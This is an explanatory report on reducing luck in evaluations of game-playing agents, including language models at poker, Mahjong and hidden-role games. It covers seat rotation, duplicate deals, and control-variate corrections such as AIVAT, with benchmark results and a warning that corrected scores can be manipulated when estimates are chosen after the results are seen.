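Every model played both sides of the hidden-role games, so He and colleagues could rate the sides separately. In The Resistance, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the Resistance side, 1296, but only 1076 as a Spy. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had the lowest rating on the Resistance side, 603, but a middling 1050 as a Spy. The rules account for some of any gap between a model's two ratings, so He and colleagues compare it with the gap that appears when every player moves at random. The rules cannot explain both gaps here, because GPT-5-mini was rated higher on the Resistance side and Qwen2.5-3B was rated higher as a Spy. Each single-side rating is based on only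 27 episodes, so smaller gaps could easily be luck.

### How much each role should count

Giving an agent equal turns in every role may not measure what the evaluator wants to know. A company that builds a bargaining agent for sellers gains little from learning how well it buys. A safety researcher may care only about how well a model deceives, and would look at its games as a Werewolf or a Spy. In Diplomacy, equal weights are natural because every game has exactly one player for each country. Eight-player Werewolf has four ordinary Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor, so dealing roles at random does not weight them equally.

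An overall score is a weighted average of the scores in each role:

$$S = \sum_r w_r s_r, \qquad \sum_r w_r = 1$$

Here *s*ᵣ is the agent's score in role *r*, and *w*ᵣ is that role's weight. A fixed seat puts all the weight on one role. A random deal weights roles by how often they occur. A balanced schedule weights them equally unless the evaluator chooses otherwise.

The choice of role weights can change which of two agents ranks higher only when each is better in a different role. Suppose A leads by *a* points in one role and B leads by *b* points in the other. A is ahead overall only if the weight on its better role is more than *b*/(*a* + *b*). For the two Werewolf players compared earlier, *a* was 10 points and *b* was 6, so A is ahead if games played as a Werewolf count for more than 6/16, or 37.5%, of the total. That threshold lies between the random-deal weight of 25% and the equal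 weight of 50%, which is why the two weightings ranked the players differently.

An evaluator who uses a balanced schedule and publishes the results for each role separately can decide later how to weight the roles, and readers can apply different weights. Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy scores can't be reweighted this way because the models never played the other six countries.

Changing the weights afterwards does cost precision. Suppose an evaluator plays 20 games in each of two roles, with equally variable results, and a reader cares about a use in which the first role occurs 90% of the time. The variance of the reweighted score is

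$$\frac{0.9^2\sigma^2}{20} + \frac{0.1^2\sigma^2}{20} = 0.041\,\sigma^2$$

This is as precise as about 24 games played in the right proportions, so 16 of the 40 games are in effect wasted. An evaluator who knew the use in advance could have avoided this by playing 36 games in the first role and 4 in the second. Playing roles in proportion to their use is therefore more efficient when the use is known, and equal turns are a sensible default when it isn't.

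It also helps to check whether a ranking depends on the weights. He et al. did this for game types. Hidden-role games made up 43% of their competitive episodes, so they recomputed the ranking with equal weight on each of five game families, and the result had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. The same check on roles would show whether the order of two agents holds for every plausible use or only for some.

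## Playing the same deal with seats exchanged

Rotating seats balances positional advantage but leaves the luck of the deal in the results. Card players reduced that luck by having two sides play the same cards. Players in Berlin and Paris reportedly tried this with whist, the forerunner of bridge, as early as 1840. Henry Jones, who wrote about whist under the name Cavendish, tested the idea in 1857 and concluded that it removed "by far the greater part of luck". Bridge tournaments later adopted it as the duplicate format.

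In a duplicate bridge match between two teams of four, one pair from team A plays the North–South cards at one table, and its other pair plays the East–West cards from the same deal at another. If A's first pair scores 620 points and its second pair loses 600, team A gains 20 points on the deal. The cards were worth about 600 points to whichever pair sat North–South, and the 20-point difference reflects how the teams played them.

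The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, applied the same idea to programs. As *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) explains, each program had a turn with the same hands, and chip stacks returned to their starting size after every hand. With two agents, A and B, the procedure has four steps:

1. Shuffle a deck and record the order of the cards.
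2. Play the hand with A in the dealer's seat and B in the other.
3. Play it again from the same deck with the agents exchanged, each starting with a full stack and no memory of the first game.
4. Average A's two results and treat the average as one observation.

The two games form a mirrored pair. If A wins 20 big blinds with a strong hand and B then wins 12 with the same hand, A's average is (20 − 12)/2, or 4 big blinds per game. Some reports score the pair differently. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* defines A's duplicate score as what A won beyond what B won from the same position, averaged over both positions, which gives 8 big blinds in this example. Published margins are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same definition.

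### How the luck cancels

Let *s* be A's advantage in skill, *L* the advantage that the cards and the seat give A in the first game, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the remaining noise in each game. Exchanging the agents reverses the sign of *L*:

$$X_1 = s + L + e_1, \qquad X_2 = s - L + e_2$$

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} = s + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}$$

Suppose *L* has a variance of 90 from deal to deal and the other noise has a variance of 10. The average of two games on separate deals then has a variance of (90 + 10)/2 = 50, while the average of a mirrored pair has a variance of 10/2 = 5. A thousand mirrored games would be as informative as ten thousand games on fresh deals.

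The same result can be written in terms of correlation, which is easier to measure. If a single game has variance *V* and the two results in a pair have correlation ρ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{V(1+\rho)}{2}$$

In the example, the correlation ρ is −0.9. A mirrored pair is no better than two fresh deals if ρ is zero, and worse if ρ is positive.

A positive correlation is possible because the skill gap can vary from deal to deal. Some poker hands are easy to play, while others require hard decisions that only the stronger agent gets right. Replaying a deal does not cancel this variation, and it leaves half as many deals to average over. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes the drawback that each pair of games counts as a single measurement. If the skill gap has variance *D* across deals, a mirrored pair has a variance of *D* + 5, against *D*/2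 + 50 for two fresh deals. Mirroring therefore helps as long as *D* is below 90, the variance due to luck. In most card games, the skill gap probably varies less than luck does.

### Why real gains are smaller

The derivation assumes that the cards help A in one game exactly as much as they hurt A in the other. But the value of good cards depends on how both agents play. For example, A may raise with a strong hand, get called and win a large pot on the last card. When B holds the same hand, A may fold at once, so the last card never matters.

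Agents often make different choices at the first decision. In the Game Arena poker tournament, GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98.3% of its hands in the dealer's seat, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 52.8%. At those rates, they would open differently on at least 45% of deals.

In some games, acting differently also changes which cards or tiles come later. In Mahjong, four players take turns drawing tiles from a shared "wall" and try to complete a winning hand. A player can also steal a tile someone else has just discarded. That player then skips a draw, which changes who receives the tiles that follow. Tang, Chen and Wu (2025), in *An Efficient Method for Assessing the Strength of Mahjong Programs*, measured the effect by playing a Mahjong program against weakened versions of itself. They used each wall for two games, moving the players one seat round after the first. Stealing changed between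 77% and 79% of the tiles that players drew after the initial deal.

Tang and colleagues divide the wall in advance, giving each seat its own supply of tiles. A player who steals sets aside the tile that would have come next, so everyone's later draws stay the same. If a player runs out, the software reshuffles the remaining tiles. This happened in 8% to 13% of games, and only about 5% of draws then differed from the original order.

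| Average error in the win rate over 1,000 games | Weakest opponent | Middle opponent | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wall, replayed | 1.33 points | 1.27 points | 1.45 points |
| Divided wall, replayed | 0.73 points | 0.93 points | 0.90 points |

With 1,000 independent games, the average error would have been between 1.1 and 1.3 points. Compared with that, replaying an ordinary wall did not visibly reduce the error, while the divided wall reduced it by roughly a quarter to a third. The size of the reduction is uncertain because each figure averages only 20 matches, but the divided wall also did better against all three opponents in matches of 500 games.

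Memory causes two further problems. An agent that remembers the first game may recognise the cards in the second, so the evaluator has to clear its memory. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes a 2015 match against the program Claudico in which each professional had a partner who played the same hands with the cards reversed, because people's memories cannot be cleared. Even when an agent cannot recognise the cards, it may have learned different things about its opponent by the time it reaches the same deal in the replay.

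Duplicate play has brought a modest gain in at least one set of computer poker tests. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) describes matches between an opponent designed to exploit weaknesses and a range of programs, including entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Duplicate matches, together with a technique that averages over all the hands an opponent could hold, narrowed the confidence intervals by roughly 20%, as much as playing about 56% more hands would. Duplicate play alone presumably contributed less than that, whereas the idealised example above would narrow the intervals by 68%. Two programs with similar styles might gain more, because their games would diverge less.

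### More than two seats

With more players, the simplest duplicate design repeats the same deal until every player has played every seat, which takes four games for four players. Each player holds every hand once, so the luck of the deal adds the same amount to everyone's total.

*Mahjong AI Competition* (Lu and Li, 2024) describes competitions that use a "duplicate game" of 24 games, one for each way of seating four players, with each seat always receiving the same tiles. Using all 24 orders also balances who sits next to whom, which matters in Mahjong because some steals are allowed only from the player on one side. The organisers combined this with a Swiss system, which matches players of similar rank in each round. The finals in 2022 and 2023 had 512 rounds, or 12,288 games if each round was one duplicate game. Botzone, the platform that hosts the competitions, kept both formats for 2026.

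Lu and Li write that the format eliminates the advantages of both lucky hands and the order of play. It balances the order of play exactly, but Tang and colleagues' results show that how much tile luck it removes depends on whether each seat keeps receiving the same tiles after a steal. Playing six deals with four rotations each, instead of one deal 24 times, would cover a wider range of situations in the same number of games, but it would balance neighbours less precisely.

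A shorter rotation can leave most of the luck in the results. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for AI agents, plays each deck twice and rotates the table by half its seats between games, so that "deal luck cancels inside the pair". This is correct for two players, but at a six-player table the player in seat 1 moves to seat 4 and never holds the other four hands.

Suppose the luck of each hand has a variance of 90 and the six hands' luck always sums to zero. The luck in a player's average over two fresh deals has a variance of 45. With half-table rotation the variance is 36, which is one fifth lower, and with all six rotations it is zero. The one-fifth reduction comes entirely from players who sit opposite each other. They hold the same two hands, so the luck cancels when an evaluator compares them. Comparisons between any other two players contain as much luck as they would over two fresh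 deals.

### Ten language models at poker

Game Arena is the first poker benchmark for language models to use the duplicate format, as far as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues know. The organisers shuffled decks for 100 hands in advance, had two models play all 100, and then had them replay the full sequence in a separate episode with the seats and cards exchanged. Each hand began with stacks of 100 big blinds.

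The software gave the models the history of the episode and, to help them learn about each other, revealed both players' private cards after each hand. Their instructions were to maximise their expected winnings, using a theoretically sound strategy except where they could exploit an opponent's habits. The first hand of the replay starts from the same conditions as the original, but by the hundredth hand each model has seen 99 hands that may have gone differently. Older competitions avoided this by treating every hand as independent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues accepted less closely matched hands to test how well models adapt.

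Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 20,000 hands. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the tournament had 900,000 hands, and each model played about 180,000.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
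| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

GPT-5.2 is clearly first and GPT-5 mini clearly last, because neither model's interval overlaps any other model's. GPT-5.2 also won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. The order of DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning is uncertain because their intervals overlap, but all three are reliably below Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

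The upper middle of the table is harder to divide. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put o3 and Grok 4 in a top tier, and GPT-5.2 and both Claude models in a middle tier. Grok 4's interval covers three quarters of Claude Opus 4.5's and part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although they describe it as largely separate from the middle tier. Grok 4 leads Opus by 9.5 big blinds per 100 hands, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 if the errors are independent, so Opus may be the better player. o3's lead over Opus is 12.1, with a margin of error of about 10, so that difference is probably real even though their intervals overlap slightly.

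These gaps are much larger than those between specialised programs. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* reports that matches among the top three entrants in the 2016 computer competition were all decided by less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands. After 180,000 hands, GPT-5.2's interval extends 7 big blinds per 100 hands either way. Narrowing it to 2.4 would take about 1.5 million hands, so this design can rank most of the ten language models but could not have separated those three programs.

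### Scheduling and resampling mirrored pairs

A mirrored pair cancels luck only if both games are completed. In the idealised example, suppose one game is missing from each of ten pairs out of 100. This loses only 5% of the games, but it raises the variance of the average by 55%, because the luck in the ten unmatched games is not cancelled. Discarding those ten games as well would limit the increase to 11%. However, discarding them can bias the average if games are missing for a reason connected with their results, such as a model crashing in long games.

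Game Arena's newer scheduler, which Plomecka and colleagues described in November 2026, is designed to complete the pairs instead. It runs about every four minutes and selects which models play next. Each ordered pair of models starts with a target number of episodes, 100 in poker, so two models can meet up to 200 times. Once confidence about which of the two is stronger exceeds 95%, the scheduler starts lowering the target. At 98% confidence, for example, the target falls from 100 to 78.

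Stopping early could easily leave one half of a mirrored pair unplayed, so the scheduler follows three further rules:

- It requests both seat orders with the same random seed and keeps the two requests next to each other in the queue.
- It counts a game that is still running, so it does not order the same game twice.
- If only one seat order exists for a seed, the missing one stays eligible even after the pair has reached its reduced target.

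Repairs do not automatically go ahead of new games, so some pairs may stay incomplete for a while.

The evaluator should also keep the pairs together when calculating the margin of error. Both Game Arena papers use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws at random from the observed results, recalculates the scores each time and reports the range that contains 95% of them. If single games are drawn, a sample can include a lucky result without the unlucky one that offsets it. In the idealised example, this would make the range about three times too wide. Drawing whole pairs avoids this problem and also guards against a range that is too narrow because the two results in a pair tend to agree.

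Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew single 100-hand episodes, so the intervals in the table above probably understate the tournament's precision. Plomecka and colleagues also drew single episodes for their main intervals, but they checked the effect of drawing mirrored pairs, which narrowed the intervals to 0.900 times their width in poker and 0.883 times in a bargaining game. Across their ten-game ranking, the average width stayed at 13.8 Elo points, and the number of model pairs with clearly different ratings rose only from 691 to 693 out of 741.

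The poker replays cancelled much less luck than those in the idealised example. The width of 0.900 means a variance of 0.81, which implies a correlation of about −0.19 between the two episodes in a pair, compared with −0.9 in the example. One likely reason is that the models' histories diverge over 100 hands. Another is that these ratings record only who won each episode, not the size of the win. The correlation between chip totals could be stronger.

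Even this weak correlation is valuable when games are expensive. The 28 models in the newer poker ranking played 29,932 episodes at a cost of about $1.04 million. Without mirroring, the same precision would have taken about 23% more episodes and cost roughly $240,000 more. Mirroring does not raise the cost per episode, because a replayed episode costs the same as a new one.

GPT-6 Astra leads the newer ranking with a poker rating of 439, but its interval overlaps with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2, which won the earlier tournament, is ninth with 363. The five models in both rankings, GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 mini, finished in the same order both times, which has a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance.

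### What replaying does not remove or measure

The scores from a mirrored pair still depend on the agents' own random choices. *AIVAT* (2016), which introduces a way to correct scores for luck, states that good play in games with hidden information generally requires randomised actions. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, states that combining duplicate play with AIVAT reduces the variance further.

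Extra pairs on fresh deals average out this randomness as well as extra replays of one deal, and they also average out differences between deals. In the notation used earlier, where *D* is the variation in the skill gap between deals, the average of five mirrored pairs has a variance of *D* + 1 if they all use the same deal and *D*/5 + 1 if each uses a different deal.

The format also cancels positional advantage without measuring it. Plomecka and colleagues list poker's first-mover advantage as "None" because duplicated hands neutralise it. The dealer still has an advantage in every hand, as Bowling and colleagues proved for limit hold'em, but averaging results over both seats removes it.

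An evaluator can recover the seat's value from the same games by subtracting the two results instead of adding them:

$$\frac{X_1 - X_2}{2} = L + \frac{e_1 - e_2}{2}$$

If A always takes the dealer's seat in the first game, the average of this quantity over many deals is the value of that seat. However, subtracting the results keeps all the luck of the cards. In the example, one mirrored pair, though the best design for measuring skill, estimates the seat's value with a variance of 95, nearly twice the variance of 50 from two games on fresh deals, one in each seat.

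A separate experiment with fresh deals and equally skilled players is a better way to measure seat advantage. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) uses self-play by the program that won the 2022 Mahjong competition to measure the average win rate and score in each of the four positions.

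## Correcting scores for luck with estimated values

Replaying a deal with the seats exchanged takes a second game, and much of the luck remains if the two games diverge. Evaluators can also correct for luck within a single game by estimating how much each card helped or hurt an agent and subtracting that amount from its score. The estimates can be crude, because errors in them make the corrected score noisier without favouring either agent.

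### Control variates

These corrections use control variates, a standard technique in statistics. A control variate is a quantity that tends to vary with the result and has a known average. Subtracting the amount by which it exceeds that average leaves the expected result unchanged but removes the noise that the two quantities share. For a result *X*, a control variate *W* and a constant *c*, the corrected result is

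$$X_{\text{corrected}} = X - c\,(W - \mathbb{E}[W])$$

With the best choice of *c*, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *W*. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%.

In blackjack, a natural control variate is the amount that a fixed baseline strategy would have won from the same cards. David Wolfe tried this in 2002. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) reports that the method could cut the standard deviation 50-fold, but that it works only for a single agent.

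When several agents play, evaluators build the control variate from estimates of how well an agent stands at each point in the game. Suppose a chance event has outcomes *o* with probabilities *p*(*o*), and *V*(*o*) is the estimated final result for the agent after outcome *o*. The correction is

$$C(o) = V(o) - \sum_{o'} p(o')\,V(o')$$

The sum is the average estimate just before the event, so the correction measures how much the event improved the agent's prospects. The evaluator subtracts the correction from the agent's score.

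An agent in a simple game might receive a good card or a bad card with equal probability. It wins 10 points on average with the good card and loses 8 with the bad one, with a variance of 4 in each case. The overall mean is +1. Each card's average lies 9 points from that mean, which adds 81 to the variance and makes the total 85. If the evaluator's estimates are exactly +10 and −8, the correction subtracts 9 points when the agent has the good card and adds 9 when it has the bad one. The corrected score then averages +1 with either card and has a variance of 4, so one corrected game is as informative as about 21 uncorrected ones.

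Less accurate estimates give the same mean with more variance:

| Estimated value of the good and bad card | Average score with the good card | Average score with the bad card | Overall mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +10 | −8 | +1 | 85 |
| +10 and −8 (exact) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| +5 and −3 (too cautious) | +6 | −4 | +1 | 29 |
| −8 and +10 (backwards) | +19 | −17 | +1 | 328 |

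Even an evaluator who mixes up the two cards gets the right answer on average, although the backwards estimates nearly quadruple the variance.

The proof takes one line. Write the average estimate before the event as *V̄* = Σ *p*(*o*)*V*(*o*). Because the probabilities add up to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_o p(o)\,\bigl(V(o) - \bar V\bigr) = \bar V - \bar V = 0$$

In a game with several chance events, the same argument applies to each event, given everything that happened before it. Each correction therefore averages zero, and so does their total. This holds whatever strategies the agents use, so an agent can raise its expected corrected score only by raising its expected real score, not by playing to suit the estimates.

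The proof does require the right probabilities, and it requires the evaluator to choose the function *V* without looking at the results.

### Estimating luck in poker

Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, developed this method for games in general and called the corrected score an "advantage sum". They proved that every unbiased way of scoring a game, given the same known probabilities, is an advantage sum for some choice of *V*. They also proved that using the true expected values as *V* gives the lowest variance of any unbiased score, and that nearly accurate values give nearly the lowest.

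One of their examples shows why the result of a hand can mislead. Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Alice raises, Bob calls, and the first three shared cards include two sixes. Bob wins nine small bets from Alice (a small bet is the fixed raise in the early rounds). However, Alice was well ahead before those cards appeared, and on the last round she saved a big bet by checking where most players would have bet. Zinkevich and colleagues judge that Alice outplayed Bob. The correction would credit her for the unlucky cards and leave the effects of both players' decisions in the score.

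Their value estimates came from DIVAT, a tool for two-player limit hold'em that Darse Billings and Morgan Kan had built. DIVAT assumes that both players bet according to the strength of their hands. For instance, if one player's hand is stronger than 70% of hands and the other's is stronger than 90%, it assumes a bet, a raise and a call. Real players bluff and set traps, so these estimates are approximate.

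The estimated values were accurate enough to be useful. Zinkevich and colleagues had an expert play 10,000 hands against a program, using a strategy the expert knew would win. The correction cut the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand, which they equate to needing 7.2 times fewer hands. It took about 800 hands to show the expert was ahead using raw winnings, and about 100 using corrected ones.

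DIVAT needed an expert to design its betting rules and covered only one form of poker. White and Bowling's tool, MIVAT, instead learns the value estimates from records of earlier games. It describes each position with numbers such as the strength of each hand and the size of the pot, and finds the weights on those numbers that minimise the variance of the corrected scores. White and Bowling learned the weights for two-player games from 450,000 hands and tested them on a separate 50,000.

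In two-player limit hold'em, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 58%, almost as much as DIVAT. It reduced it by 23% in no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, and by 18% in six-player limit hold'em. Getting the same precision without MIVAT would take 5.6, 1.7 and 1.5 times as many hands, respectively. White and Bowling suggest that better descriptions of the game would help. Their description of the six-player game, for example, left out the seats of the players still in the hand.

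White and Bowling also divide a result into three parts:

result = skill + luck + position

Position is the estimated value at the start of the game, luck is the sum of the changes that chance events cause, and skill is the sum of the changes that all the players' decisions cause. Subtracting luck from the score leaves both skill and position, so the evaluator still has to have each agent play each seat equally often. Alternatively, the evaluator can assign seats at random, treat the assignment as the first chance event, and correct for it in the same way as for a dealt card.

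### Using an agent's strategy

MIVAT corrects for the cards but not for the agents' own random choices. It also scores only the hand an agent held, although the agent might have played many other hands the same way. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) showed how to include those other hands, which later papers call "imaginary observations".

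The method works because an opponent cannot see the agent's private cards. If the agent had held different cards and made the same bets, the opponent would have responded with the same probabilities. The evaluator can therefore average the result over all the cards the agent could have held, without knowing the opponent's strategy. The evaluator weights each hand according to how likely the agent was to make those bets with it.

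Suppose an agent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. It always bets with the strong hand and bets a quarter of the time with the weak one. In one game, the agent bets and the opponent calls. The strong hand would win 10 points here, and the weak hand would lose 10. Given the bet, the agent has the strong hand with probability 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. The evaluator therefore records 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, whichever hand the agent held.

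Bowling and colleagues also include the results of folding at earlier points in the hand. They prove that the average is unbiased when the evaluator can see all the cards after the game, but it may be biased if the opponent's folded cards stay hidden.

AIVAT combines this averaging with corrections for chance, and adds corrections for an agent's own choices. If the evaluator knows that an agent bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, the decision to bluff is like a card with a 30% probability. The evaluator can correct for it in the same way. Burch and colleagues give the full formula for a finished game *z* as

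$$\text{AIVAT}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z' \in W} \pi(z')\,v(z')}{\sum_{z' \in W} \pi(z')} + \sum_{H} k_H(z)$$

The first term is the average over imaginary observations. *W* contains the real game and the games that would have looked the same to the opponent, and *v*(*z*′) is the agent's result in game *z*′. The weight π(*z*′) is the part of the game's probability that comes from chance and the known strategy, since the opponent's part cancels.

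The second term adds a correction for each chance event and each choice by an agent whose strategy is known:

$$k_H(z) = \sum_a P(a)\,U(a) - U(a_O)$$

*H* is a point in the game, together with the versions of it that look the same to the opponent. *P*(*a*) is the probability of action or card *a*, averaged over those versions. *U*(*a*) is the estimated value after *a*, averaged over the versions and weighted by how likely each one is once *a* has occurred. *a*_O is the action or card that occurred. The sum is the average value before the event, and the last term is the value after it. Together they are the correction *C* with its sign reversed, because the formula adds the correction instead of subtracting it. Their average is zero for the same reason that *C*'s is.

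Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of a weak program. The value estimates came from a heavily simplified version of the game.

| Score | Standard deviation per hand | Value of one hand, in uncorrected hands |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 13.0 big blinds | 1 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 big blinds | 1.5 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 8.0 big blinds | 2.6 |
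| AIVAT | 4.0 big blinds | 10 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation roughly threefold, so it needed about a tenth as many hands to reach the same precision. After 10,000 hands, the 95% margin of error would be 25 big blinds per 100 hands for raw winnings and 8 for AIVAT. The reduction was about the same when one of the weak programs faced a much stronger opponent.

Better value estimates can considerably further reduce the number of games needed. The 2018 version of *AIVAT* reports an 85% cut in standard deviation in a match between people and the program DeepStack, which gives the same precision as playing 44 times as many games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that the estimates came from DeepStack's own calculations during play.

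Knowing more players' strategies does not always make corrected scores less noisy. Burch and colleagues tested a near-perfect player of Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game, against an opponent that called or raised at random. Correcting the scores with only the near-perfect player's strategy reduced their standard deviation from 5.8 chips to 1.4, but adding the random player's strategy raised it to 1.8. The value estimates were based on good play from both sides, so they fitted the random player's choices badly.

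### When action probabilities are missing

Poker programs usually calculate a probability for each action and then draw one at random, so their developers can supply the probabilities AIVAT needs. A language model writes some reasoning and then names an action, so its probability of raising is the total probability of every text that ends in a raise. Nobody can calculate that total exactly, even with full access to the model.

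An evaluator could estimate the probabilities by asking the model for the same decision many times, but AIVAT needs them for every hand the model might have held. Before any shared cards appear, there are 1,225 such hands after removing the opponent's two cards, so asking 20 times about each would take 24,500 queries for one decision. AIVAT also divides by these probabilities, so errors in the estimates could bias the score.

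| Part of AIVAT | What the evaluator must know |
|---|---|
| Correction for cards | The probability of each card, and both players' private cards |
| Average over imaginary hands | How likely the agent was to act as it did with every hand it could have held |
| Correction for the agent's choices | The probability of every available action with each of those hands |

The evaluator can correct for the luck of the cards without any input from the model. If two language models play each other and neither supplies action probabilities, AIVAT becomes equivalent to MIVAT, which reduced variance much less than full AIVAT in no-limit hold'em. The evaluator can also add duplicate deals.

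An evaluator can correct for more of the luck when a language model plays a program with a known strategy, by averaging over the program's possible hands and correcting for its random choices. In a two-player game, one player's winnings are the other's losses, so the model's corrected score is the program's with the sign reversed.

### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that works this way. Researchers can use it to test an agent against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that plays nearly perfectly. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, a former winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

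Each language model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. It received a text description of the hand so far and had no outside tools. The table below shows some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands. The paper's main results table gives one standard error for some models and a 95% margin for others, so the margins below are all recalculated at 95%.

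| Agent | Raw winnings | Luck-corrected score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | ±7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | ±4.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | ±15.1 |
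| Folding or checking every time | −63.1 | −64.6 | ±3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | ±25.6 |

In raw winnings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat GTO Wizard AI, one of the strongest poker programs in the world, but both clearly lost after correction for luck. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over all the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers this to 5.5. GPT-5.4 also gained an estimated 9.6 from lucky cards and 13.8 from the program's random choices, and subtracting both gives a corrected score of −17.8.

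Provost and colleagues state the same tenfold saving in hands that Burch and colleagues found. In the scores Provost and colleagues published for 15 language-model entries, the correction typically changed a score by about 25 big blinds per 100 hands, and the corrected scores have a typical standard error of about 7. If the luck removed is independent of the noise that remains, these figures roughly imply that the correction reduced the variance 12-fold. The same calculation gives about 29-fold for the nine models that lost less than 50 big blinds per 100 hands. With only nine results, anything from about 14-fold to 94-fold is plausible, so tenfold may well understate the saving for the stronger models.

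The saving matters because strong models are expensive to test. Testing GPT-5.4 on 5,000 hands cost $1,915. Reaching the same precision with raw winnings would have taken at least 50,000 hands and cost about $19,000.

Even with the correction, 5,000 hands are too few to separate the leading models. The first four in the table differ by at most 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands, which is less than the margin of error on the difference between any two of them. Grok 4 is not reliably better than an agent that never bets or calls.

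Grok 4's result also differs sharply from its third place in the first Game Arena tournament, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished eighth. Against GTO Wizard AI, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Grok 4 by 30 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of about 17. The two evaluations used different stacks, prompts, settings and opponents. Grok 4 made much of its Game Arena profit from a few weak players, whereas GTO Wizard AI makes few mistakes that a player could profit from.

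GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents either. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock breaks even against an opponent that chooses at random, but an opponent that noticed the habit would beat it every time. Provost and colleagues found that language models are predictable because they vary their play too little. The models would probably lose more to an opponent that tried to exploit this, and no correction for luck can measure how much more.

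The smaller margins of error make it possible to detect improvements in a model's play. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave models expert advice for each situation and limited them to a few reasonable actions. GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The difference of 7.5 has a standard error of about 3.3, so luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Raw winnings over about 5,000 hands would have been far too noisy to show this improvement.

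The improvement is due to the model and the added software together. The expert rules alone, with no language model choosing among the permitted actions, also lost 13.2.

### Choosing estimates after seeing the results

The corrections are provably unbiased, which means they average zero over endless play. In any actual match their total is usually not zero, which is how they offset the luck of that match. An evaluator who has already seen the results can therefore use the corrections to manipulate the score.

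In the earlier game with two cards, if the agent gets the good card in 7 of 10 games, its raw average is likely to be about (7 × 10 − 3 × 8)/10, or 4.6. If the cards' estimated values are *x* points above and below their average, the correction lowers the agent's mean score by (7*x* − 3*x*)/10, or 0.4*x*. The accurate choice, *x* = 9, lowers the mean to the true value of 1. But choosing *x* = 100 would lower it to −35.4, and choosing *x* = −100 would raise it to 44.6.

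With two cards, such absurd estimates would be easy to spot because they would make the scores vary wildly. But a real poker match contains thousands of situations, and an evaluator who can set a separate value for each can change the average while keeping the variance low.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately chose values that minimised the variance of the corrected scores for 10,000 hands between the program Pluribus and 13 professionals. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors between 2.5 and 11.3. They cannot all have won, since every chip one player wins comes from another.

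They then chose values to support a particular conclusion. For each player, they found one set of values that showed the player winning and another that showed the player losing. Every result was at least 19 standard errors from zero.

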